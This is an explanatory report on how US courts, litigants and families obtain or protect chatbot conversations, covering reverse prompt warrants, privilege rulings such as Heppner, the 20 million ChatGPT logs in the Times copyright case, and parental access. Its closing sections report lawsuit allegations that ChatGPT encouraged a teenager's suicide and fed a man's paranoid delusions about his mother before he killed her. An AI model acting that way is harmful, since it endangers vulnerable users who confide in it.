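Laperruque and Ringrose describe two tests that courts might adopt. Under the stricter one, the police would need probable cause to believe that everyone the warrant covered had committed the crime, which would rule out most reverse warrants. Under the looser one, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at the hearing, the police would only need to show that each person was likely to provide evidence as a suspect or a witness. Even that test could be hard to meet with chatbot prompts. Someone whose phone was beside a bank during a robbery may have seen the robber, but someone who typed the bank's address into a chatbot probably saw nothing.

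Suarez and Mieczkowski suggest that users could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 2023 Colorado case, the court held that a warrant for search history must meet an especially exacting standard because searching involves free expression. The argument should be stronger for prompts, which are usually longer and more personal than searches.

Investigators can answer that they sometimes have no other way to find a dangerous person. In the Maine case, they were looking for someone who ran child abuse sites and had hidden his identity. If courts allow only warrants as narrow as the Maine one, the police will lose some cases in which they know what a suspect probably asked but not the exact words.

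Once one agency finds that a technique works, others tend to copy it. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A chatbot company could do something similar by keeping the history on the user's phone and erasing its own copy after each reply. In the Maine case, erasing every chat after 30 days would have been enough to leave OpenAI with no record to match the suspect's prompt against, because the agents got their warrant about five months after he typed it.

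## Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

Conversations with a chatbot are generally not privileged in the United States. A person who asks ChatGPT about a crime or a divorce can't keep the exchange out of court on the ground that the same conversation with a lawyer would have been privileged. But several judges have used a separate rule, called work product, to protect chats that people wrote to prepare for a lawsuit.

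The rulings described here come from federal trial courts and from state courts in New York and Texas, as of early December 2026.

### Privilege and work product

A privilege lets a person keep certain confidential communications out of a case even if they are relevant. Courts read privileges narrowly because each one deprives them of evidence. The attorney-client privilege covers a communication only if it was between a client and her lawyer, its purpose was legal advice, and they meant to keep it confidential and did so. It doesn't protect the facts they discussed. A client who tells her lawyer about a bank transfer can keep that conversation private, but her opponent can still get the bank's records.

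Work product is material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, such as notes on a witness or a draft argument.

| | Attorney-client privilege | Work product |
|---|---|---|
| Does a lawyer have to be involved? | Yes | Courts disagree |
| What usually ends the protection | Telling an outsider | Telling the opponent, or making it likely that the opponent will find out |
| Can the other side overcome it? | Only through narrow exceptions, such as for communications that further a crime | Sometimes, if it badly needs the material and can't get the equivalent elsewhere |

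Typing something into a chatbot puts attorney-client privilege at greater risk than work-product protection, because disclosure to any outsider can waive the privilege, while work-product protection is usually lost only through disclosure to an opponent. A chatbot provider is rarely the opponent, but someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a lawsuit against OpenAI might lose both protections.

### Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude

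Heppner was the chairman of GWG Holdings, which went bankrupt in 2022. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew that he was the target of a fraud investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defense. He included information from his lawyers and later shared the reports with them, but they had not asked him to use Claude.

FBI agents seized the reports when they searched his home in November 2025. His lawyers told prosecutors that about 31 of the documents recorded exchanges with Claude and claimed they were privileged. The prosecutors agreed not to read them until the judge ruled.

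Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled for the prosecutors. He gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege:

- **Claude is not a lawyer.** Rakoff considered this enough to decide the issue. Some commentators had compared a chatbot to a word processor, which people can use without losing privilege. He replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that every recognized privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship."
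- **The chats were not confidential.** Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected prompts and replies, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
- **Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer.** Rakoff found this a closer question because Heppner said he had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But he had acted without their direction, and Claude itself disclaims giving legal advice. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

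The second reason is the most open to challenge. Rakoff cited Anthropic's February 2025 policy but did not mention that, at the time, the company generally trained on personal chats only if users had opted in. The policy's disclosure terms support him better. Four months after his ruling, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that people can keep a constitutional right to privacy in data on a company's servers. That makes it harder to argue that users give up all privacy by storing data with a company, though it does not make chats privileged.

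Rakoff added that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On that view, a client who pastes her lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained could lose privilege over the email's contents.

If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, the result might have been different. Courts sometimes extend the privilege to an expert, such as an accountant, who helps a lawyer advise a client, and Rakoff wrote that Claude might arguably have played that role.

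Rakoff also rejected the work-product claim, because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of the ruling surprising. In 2021, another judge in the same district had protected material that a party prepared without a lawyer's direction, but Rakoff disagreed with that decision.

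The FBI already had Heppner's notes, although Arshad (2026) writes in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* that the court ordered him to hand them over. The difference matters because a federal rule generally lets defendants withhold documents they made for their own defense when prosecutors request evidence before trial. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply to documents seized under a warrant, so Heppner might have kept the notes private if the agents had not found them.

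A jury convicted Heppner of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and false statements to auditors on May 7, 2026, after a three-week trial (United States Attorney's Office, *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503*, 2026). It is unclear whether the jurors saw the Claude documents. In October the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date. He had changed lawyers and reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, 2026).

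### Sohyon Warner's ChatGPT records

On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the chats of Sohyon Warner, who was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, without a lawyer. The company had demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Anthony Patti (2026) denied Gilbarco's motion, first because the company had filed it after the deadline. He added that the material it sought was barely relevant, if at all, and was Warner's work product. He wrote that she had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons," and she had not disclosed anything to Gilbarco or made it likely that the company would see it. Since the late filing was enough to decide the motion, the rest of his reasoning carries less weight as precedent.

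The two rulings can both stand. Patti did not decide whether attorney-client privilege covered Warner's chats. On work product, Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers but worked without their direction. The National Law Review notes this difference and suggests that both judges may have been right on their facts. The State Bar of Michigan's journal obscures the difference by describing Heppner as unrepresented.

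The two judges also applied different rules. Warner's case was civil, and the federal civil rule protects material prepared "by or for another party or its representative," which covers a party who works alone. Rakoff relied on earlier decisions about the purpose of work-product protection, which he took to be shielding lawyers' thinking.

It is harder to reconcile their views of what a chatbot is. Quinn Emanuel's *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026), from the firm that represented Heppner at trial, presents AI platforms as tools. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's ruling and treats the chatbot more like another party to the conversation. Both descriptions fit how people use chatbots, since the same person may use one to tidy up a letter and then ask it whether she is likely to go to prison.

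### Later rulings

Most later civil rulings have followed Patti. In *Morgan v. V2X* in March, Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, held that Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer without a lawyer, could claim work-product protection for his use of AI. She reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, so using those systems can't by itself end all confidentiality. But she required Morgan to name any AI tool into which he had put the employer's confidential information.

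In a New York case over a business dispute, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts and replies that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to draft court filings, and for any chats that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. Rhonda Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, canceled the subpoena. She relied almost entirely on Dominguez Braswell's reasoning, so her decision adds little new argument, but it shows that an opponent can't always get around the protection by seeking the provider's copy.

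In Texas, Judge Grant Dorfman went further in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* by protecting the ChatGPT chats of a party that had lawyers. He read the chats privately and protected most of them. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan et al., 2026) argues that Rakoff's ruling and the civil decisions mostly reflect different circumstances. That explanation fits the cases of Warner, Morgan and Recchio, who had no lawyers. It fits *Tate* less well, because Dorfman disagreed with Rakoff, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* Texas's rule covers material prepared "by or for a party," so the disagreement may matter most in courts whose rules have no such wording.

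In October a federal court in Florida was more cautious. According to a case tracker from the law firm Crowell (2026), the defendant in *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach* wanted to withhold all his communications with AI platforms. The court refused to protect them as a group but allowed him to claim protection for individual documents if he had evidence that he had prepared them for litigation. He did not need to show that a lawyer had directed him. This approach seems the most practical, because the same account may contain chats about a lawsuit and chats about recipes or holiday plans.

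Expert witnesses get less protection because the other side is entitled to test their methods. In a case against Shell, a court ordered an expert to produce the prompts she used in her analysis. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a district judge's ruling that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reviewed were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts.

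None of these decisions binds other courts, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on the issue. An appeal by Heppner could produce the first such ruling, unless the appeals court decides his case on other grounds.

Formal guidance from bar associations has focused on lawyers' own use of AI. In its 2024 opinion on generative AI, the American Bar Association told lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting her confidential information into a tool that learns from it. The opinion does not settle what happens when the client uses a chatbot herself.

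Work-product protection also can't help most chatbot users, because they are not preparing for a lawsuit. It would not cover the woman's questions about her biopsy or the messages of a young man who is thinking of suicide.

### The proposal for an "AI privilege"

Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, after the court in The New York Times's lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats. He argued that a conversation with an AI should be protected like a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

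The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) offers the strongest support for treating chatbot conversations as privileged. A police officer had shot a man dead, and the man's family wanted the notes from her counseling sessions. The Court held that the sessions were privileged because patients who feared disclosure would not speak openly. It reasoned that without the privilege, much of the evidence the family wanted would never have existed, so courts would gain little by refusing it, while patients would lose the benefit of treatment.

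The same could be true of chatbots if fear of a lawsuit, like fear of a police report, stops people from asking for help. People who can't afford a lawyer or therapist have the most reason to ask a chatbot, so under current rules they get less privacy than people who can pay.

But people already tell chatbots a great deal without a privilege. Dominguez Braswell, citing research by King and colleagues, notes that users often don't understand what happens to the information they share. A legal risk can't deter people who don't know about it, although more of them may learn of it as chats turn up in court. The comparison with doctors is also weaker than it sounds, because most states recognize a doctor-patient privilege but federal courts generally don't.

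Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Rakoff quotes, objects in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025) that a chatbot has no professional duties. Nobody can discipline Claude, whereas a lawyer who betrays a client can lose her license. A law could address this objection by limiting the privilege to requests for legal, medical or psychological help made to chatbots whose companies accept an enforceable duty of confidentiality. Judges would then have to separate those requests from the rest of a user's chats, perhaps by reading the chats privately, as Dorfman did.

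A broad privilege could also protect the provider from lawsuits. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, its replies may be the main evidence against the provider. The attorney-client privilege avoids a similar problem because it belongs to the client and doesn't apply when a client sues her lawyer for malpractice. An AI privilege could likewise belong only to the user and end when the user or his estate sues the provider. The law would need to mention the estate, since the attorney-client privilege generally survives a client's death.

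That would still leave out other users' chats. A family trying to prove that a company knew its chatbot often gave dangerous answers might need conversations from hundreds of strangers, none of whom had waived the privilege. A court could allow de-identified copies under strict limits, but some of those people might still be recognizable.

Another objection is that a privilege restricts what courts can use as evidence, not what a company does with its data. OpenAI could keep training on chats and letting its reviewers read them while bereaved families had to fight for access. In August 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss a privacy lawsuit, arguing that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Rakoff gave a similar reason for finding that Heppner's chats were not confidential.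 A company that wants its users to have a privilege could start by promising them more confidentiality.

A legislature could make that promise a condition of the privilege, so that it covered only chats the provider did not use for training or advertising. Staff could still review signs of imminent danger and report them to the police. This version would probably protect the biopsy conversation, and perhaps Heppner's reports, but probably not Ryan Schaefer's message about having smashed several cars, since he was not asking for professional help.

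No US legislature appears to have enacted an AI privilege. Federal courts can also create privileges, as the Supreme Court did for psychotherapy in *Jaffee*, but by then all 50 states had some form of psychotherapy privilege.

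## What can the other side in a lawsuit obtain?

In a US lawsuit, each side can usually obtain the other's own chatbot conversations if they are relevant and not privileged. The conversations of people outside the case are harder to get, and generally have to come from the company that stores them. But in January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the newspapers and authors suing it over copyright.

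The rules described here are for US civil cases, mainly in federal courts, as of early December 2026.

### Asking an opponent for his own chats

R.K.C., the teenager who asked ChatGPT what his father meant about a million-dollar settlement, was suing four social media companies for harming his mental health. That made his moods and family life relevant, and the companies' lawyers filed his chats in court. ConsumerAffairs (2026) described his case as a "bellwether," meaning its trial could have helped lawyers assess thousands of similar claims.

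He settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and dropped his claims against Meta days before the trial. Meta says it paid him nothing. Mike Morgan, a partner at one of the firms that represented him, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that the chats had "no bearing" on how the case ended. Morgan had an obvious reason to play down the chats, but his colleagues attributed the withdrawal to the strain of a trial lasting weeks.

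The chats affected how outsiders saw the lawsuit. Techdirt's *Some Parents Are Treating Suing Social Media As A Get Rich Quick* cites the question about the father as a sign that parents are using their children to make money. It says the father told the boy to keep pursuing the case because it would make him a million dollars. The boy didn't mention any such instruction in his message to ChatGPT.

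In Michigan, a tire salesman's chats hurt him more directly. His former employer sued him in 2025 for soliciting its customers after he joined a rival. After several months of discovery, his lawyer offered a full search of his devices to show he had nothing to hide. The employer found that, after the lawsuit began, he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo, if subpoenaed, could still retrieve an email he had deleted a year earlier.

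The employer argued that he had tampered with evidence and that the chat undermined his claim that he never signed a noncompete agreement. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees. She has not decided the lawsuit itself. The chat does not show what was in the email.

Litigants can request companies' chats too. In the copyright case, OpenAI and Microsoft demanded more than 80,000 logs from an AI tool that The New York Times used internally, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times' Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025). They wanted to show that people use OpenAI's models in ways that don't infringe copyright. The Times replied that the logs were irrelevant.

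### Why lawyers ask the user first

A lawyer who wants an opponent's ChatGPT history could subpoena OpenAI, but the Stored Communications Act may forbid OpenAI from complying. The Act has an exception for police with a warrant but none for civil lawsuits. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California applied this rule to private messages on Facebook and MySpace.

Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) expects courts to treat chatbots the same way, though it found no reported decision on the question. It also cites *Frank v. Gaos*, a lawsuit over Google search queries, as a sign that the law protects such text, but that case ended in a settlement, which is poor evidence of what the law is. Neither the December ruling on the Tumbler Ridge chats nor *Assini v Hayward*, in which a judge canceled a subpoena to OpenAI, resolved the question.

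The other side can avoid this uncertainty by asking the user for the records. Federal rules require a party to produce relevant records in her "possession, custody, or control," and she controls a chat history that she can open or export. She can't refuse just because the text is on OpenAI's servers. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a court ordered the city to authorize the release of text messages stored by a pager company. In 2012, a court in Kansas ordered a man to consent to the release of his emails by the company that stored them.

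This works only if the chats still exist. Colorado Lawyer advises lawyers to tell clients to opt out of data retention "whenever possible" and to export and save relevant chats when a lawsuit is coming. A client can safely do both only if she opts out before there is a dispute, because deleting relevant chats afterwards could lead to penalties.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the court later combined its case with those of other publishers and authors. The publishers object to the use of their articles for training, and they also claim that ChatGPT reproduces the articles in its replies. They needed users' conversations to prove the second claim.

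In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep all its chats. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, she asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymize the chats of users who wanted them deleted. On May 13 she ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

The order covered chats from people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including chats they had deleted, and data from businesses using the API without zero data retention. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exemptions as ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention. The usual deletion rules continued to apply only to these exempt customers.

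OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and Wang formally lifted it in an October 9 order. Willison (2025), a software developer who followed the case on his blog, noted that the chats already saved would remain accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged.

On October 22 OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The data starts in April, before the May order, probably because OpenAI's servers still held chats that users had deleted in the previous 30 days. A small legal and security team can open the data, but only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI gave no date for erasing it.

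If the woman with the biopsy result had deleted her chat in June 2025, the preservation order would have required OpenAI to keep it against her wishes. The order would also have saved the last conversations the 22-year-old deleted if he had died that summer, so his parents could have asked for them.

### Twenty million strangers' conversations

OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage. It told the court that it could search compressed conversations by date and a few other details, but not by their text. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted.

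The sample consists of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). It excludes business, education and API accounts. It also excludes the deleted chats OpenAI saved under the preservation order, because those date from 2025.

In October 2025 OpenAI proposed searching the sample for the publishers' content and handing over only the matches. The publishers accused it of breaking an agreement to produce the whole sample. OpenAI replied that the two sides had never settled that point. On November 7 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed.

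In its objection, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers themselves expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, to be relevant. It cited *Nichols v. Noom*, in which another judge in the same district had ordered a keyword search of users' chats with a weight-loss coach. It also cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court stopped the handover of thousands of wiretapped calls because the lower court had not limited it to relevant ones.

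Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. (Some reports give January 6.) He agreed with her that three safeguards protected users:

- The sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI had stored.
- OpenAI would remove names and other private details.
- A protective order already limited who could see the material and what they could do with it.

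Data Privacy and Security Insider explains that Stein gave two main reasons for refusing the keyword search. First, chats without any of the publishers' text could still be relevant to OpenAI's own defense of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. That defense depends partly on whether ChatGPT competes with the original articles, so the other ways people use it matter. Second, OpenAI had found no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

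He distinguished *Rajaratnam* because investigators had secretly recorded the calls in that case, whereas ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted" their messages to OpenAI. This reasoning has looked weaker since the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* in June, but that decision limits police searches and does not govern discovery between private parties.

OpenAI's objection did not mention the Stored Communications Act, so Stein did not have to decide whether the Act protects chats from this kind of order. OpenAI might have been able to rely on the Act even as a defendant. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), where YouTube was the defendant, a judge in the same district held that the Act has no exception for civil discovery. A company could still raise the question elsewhere.

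### What has happened to the sample

OpenAI says it has complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and hired consultants were to have access.

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), they date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They may therefore be more likely to contain copies of those works. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as "recently discovered" and anonymous. The two sides still had to work out privacy protections. The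 order brought the total, including the original sample, to 108 million logs, close to the 120 million that OpenAI had resisted producing in 2025.

On July 9, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the ones they had selected, and removed so much text that the rest was "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample they had fought to obtain, and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying of their work.

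The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search chats. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company could not search a large set of chats for specific content. The publishers say his testimony in April 2026 showed that OpenAI had already searched for their content. The public version of their filing blacks out the key passages. If they are right, the police may also be able to ask OpenAI for more than the company has suggested, since a reverse prompt warrant depends on the same ability.

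The Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson calling the allegations "blatantly false." In August, OpenAI told the court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

OpenAI was still using the sample in October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes a brief in which the company says its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. According to the brief, the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates.

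This use of the sample supports Stein's view that unrelated chats were relevant, because OpenAI now relies on how many there are. OpenAI could have calculated a similar rate from a keyword search, but the publishers would have had to trust that its search had found every copy. The figure also provides little evidence about ChatGPT today, since the sample ends in November 2024.

Microsoft has handed over 8.2 million Copilot conversations, chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that an expert for the publishers found that 59,545 of them, about one in 138, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content. This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft's chats were not a random sample and because a 16-word match may be only a short quotation.

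As of November 2, the publishers were still waiting for the court to rule on whether it could decide the main copyright questions without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

### How likely is it that one person's chats are in the sample?

Twenty million conversations are a tiny share of "tens of billions," equal to 0.1% of 20 billion or 0.025% of 80 billion. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) puts the share at 0.5%, but that would mean OpenAI had stored only four billion conversations, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

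The share is the chance that any one conversation is in the sample. A person's chance also depends on how many conversations she has had. If f is the share and n is the number of her conversations, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Conversations stored | Share in the sample | Chance for someone with 100 conversations | Chance for someone with 1,000 |
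|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 40 billion | 0.05% | 5% | 39% |
| 80 billion | 0.025% | 2% | 22% |

These figures assume a random draw from everything OpenAI had stored. The real sample came from a smaller pool, consumer chats from a two-year period, so people who used ChatGPT heavily in those years were more likely to have a chat included than the table shows. Anyone who started using it in 2025 had no chats in that pool.

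The harm to a person whose chat is in the sample depends on what she wrote and who reads it. OpenAI can remove names, but the remaining details may still identify someone. In 2006 AOL posted the search queries of 650,000 users online without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI cites this episode against the Times. But anyone could read AOL's data, while a court order bars the publishers' lawyers and consultants from disclosing the chats.

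### Who is right about privacy?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the preservation order while it was in force. It argued that the court had overridden the privacy of millions of people without a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence. It said the order rested on a guess that people who delete chats are probably infringers covering their tracks. OpenAI called the order an overreach that broke the company's promises to users.

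EFF and OpenAI have the better case against the preservation order. People delete chats for all sorts of reasons, and the court made OpenAI keep everyone's for months. The sample the two sides later argued over came from an earlier period. The publishers can reply, if they can prove it, that OpenAI had already deleted billions of chats they needed. Even then, an order to set aside a random sample of newly deleted chats, with names removed, might have protected the evidence while intruding much less on users' privacy.

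The publishers have a stronger case on the 20 million. They told the court that their lawyers and experts had obeyed the confidentiality rules throughout two years of litigation. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy attorney at the Federal Trade Commission, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that he couldn't imagine those lawyers trying to identify anyone. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, called OpenAI's resistance a reasonable public relations reaction but not a reasonable legal one. (Sag has since filed a brief supporting OpenAI on fair use, so he is hardly a partisan of the Times.)

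ChatGPT wrote the replies in every conversation in the sample, and the publishers are suing over those replies. Google doesn't write its users' emails, so OpenAI's argument that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages relies on a weak comparison. OpenAI is more convincing when it says that a protective order does not make reading strangers' messages harmless. The people in the sample had no chance to object, and a leak could expose them even if every lawyer obeyed the order.

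Kriger also argued that if OpenAI "really cared about privacy," it wouldn't collect so much data. If the company had erased ordinary chats after 30 days, it would have had no two-year history to hand over. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't help users, who could only limit how long OpenAI kept their chats by deleting them. Erasing the chats would also have left the publishers with much less evidence.

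In the dispute over redaction, OpenAI says that removing names doesn't protect people enough, while the publishers say the redaction removed so much that they can't use what is left. A copyright expert can at least look for matching text without knowing anything about the user. Removing personal details would be a bigger problem in a case about a chatbot's effect on someone's mental health, because the replies make sense only alongside what the person had said about herself.

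Such requests have already spread beyond copyright cases. In November 2025, New Mexico's attorney general won a ruling that Meta must include AI chatbot records in the state's lawsuit over harm to children, though it was not yet clear which records, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Sag "absolutely" expects similar demands in lawsuits alleging that chatbots manipulated or psychologically abused their users.

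## What can parents and bereaved families see?

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can change settings and receive some safety alerts, but OpenAI doesn't let them read the chats. If the child dies, they can usually read whatever is on an unlocked phone. They may have to go to court to get anything more from OpenAI. US law protects the text of a dead person's communications more strictly than other digital property.

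The rules described here are American unless another country is named, as of early December 2026.

### Parents of living teenagers

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents can turn off voice mode, image generation and memory, and set hours when their teenager can't use ChatGPT. They can also turn off the use of the teenager's chats for training, which is on by default. The teenager has to agree to link accounts and can unlink them at any time, though OpenAI then tells the parent.

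OpenAI sends parents alerts about self-harm and accounts deactivated over violence, and may also tell them if trained reviewers find signs of disordered eating. An alert briefly describes the type of concern without quoting the chat, and support staff won't provide a transcript. A parent could therefore learn that her son may be thinking about self-harm, but not whether he has a plan or what ChatGPT told him.

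The other companies' entries in this table describe the controls as they announced them in 2025:

| | What a parent can change | What a parent learns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Features, memory, training, hours of use | Alerts about a few serious dangers |
| Character.AI | Nothing through its parental report | Time spent and favorite characters, in a weekly email |
| Google (children under 13) | Whether the child can use Gemini | When the child first uses it |
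| Meta | Access to AI characters, all or individually | Topics the teenager discusses |

None of the four companies listed full transcripts among these controls. Character.AI's report matters less now, because in November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats. Parents learn more from the topics Meta shows them than from a count of hours, but a topic like "mental health" could refer to a crisis or a school essay.

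### Should parents be able to read the chats?

Some teenagers ask a chatbot about things that would put them in danger at home if a parent found out. A girl might ask whether what her stepfather does to her is abuse, and the transcript could go to him. Other teenagers would respond to monitoring by ending the link or opening a second account, and their parents would then lose the alerts too. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that worked with OpenAI on the controls, called them "a good starting point" that works best alongside conversations at home.

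But the alerts depend on a company's software and reviewers, who don't know the child. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in a lawsuit filed in October 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. If so, a list of topics might have shown only "philosophy." A parent reading the conversations would have had a better chance of noticing that something was wrong.

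A reasonable compromise would be for the most serious alerts to include a short excerpt of the conversation, with the chatbot's replies, unless reviewers see signs that a parent is contributing to the problem. The teenager would keep most of her privacy, and the parent would know what was wrong.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, disputes what OpenAI now tells parents. Its first paragraph reads only "Not so," with a footnote citing the company's page for parents.

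US federal law gives parents a right of access only for children under 13. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act lets them review the personal information an online service has collected from the child, which should include chats. ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, so the right is more useful to parents whose younger children use Gemini. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for handling suicidal messages and to remind minors to take breaks, but it does not give parents access to transcripts. In the EU and Britain, the right to a copy of the data belongs to the child, although a parent can generally use it on behalf of a child too young to understand that right.

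A parent who knows the phone's passcode can still read the saved chats, but not the ones the teenager has deleted.

### Adam Raine

Matthew and Maria Raine found their son Adam's chats on his phone after he died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. They say he had started using ChatGPT for homework (WJBC, 2025). His father said that once he was inside the account, he found Adam had been using ChatGPT "in ways that I had no idea was possible."

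Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The next month, they told a US Senate committee that ChatGPT had spent months "coaching him towards suicide" (Raine and Raine, 2025). PolitiFact quotes a reply from the court records in which the chatbot told Adam that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see." It then said it was still listening and still his friend.

In its answer, filed in November, OpenAI argued that a "full reading" of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death, according to Claims Journal (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could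 not read them.

The two accounts could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still encourage a user on other nights. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how long the conversations were and what came after each recommendation, which only someone with the full text can check.

In December OpenAI added that the family wanted only part of the transcripts sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision. The parents were therefore asking for more of the record to be public than OpenAI had been. That makes it less likely that they were trying to hide the passages OpenAI relies on, although the part they wanted sealed might matter too.

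### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, at the home they shared in Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours and posted some of the conversations on social media.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother's printer was a surveillance device and portrayed her as part of a conspiracy against him (Courthouse News, *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025).

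The bank had to build much of its complaint on what Soelberg chose to post. According to Fortune (2025), it alleges that OpenAI declined to provide the full history, including the chats from his final days, and cited a separate confidentiality agreement. In the public chats, Soelberg doesn't discuss killing his mother or himself. The missing ones might show that ChatGPT encouraged him, that it tried to stop him, or that he never raised the subject. In its first public response, OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings.

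Adams was not the ChatGPT user, which weakens the bank's claim to the chats as her executor. Emily Lyons administers Soelberg's estate, according to Courthouse News, and has filed a separate lawsuit over his death. She can use the inheritance rules for digital accounts, while the bank has to rely on discovery or on her cooperation. She might not want to help, because a victim's estate can sometimes sue the killer's estate.

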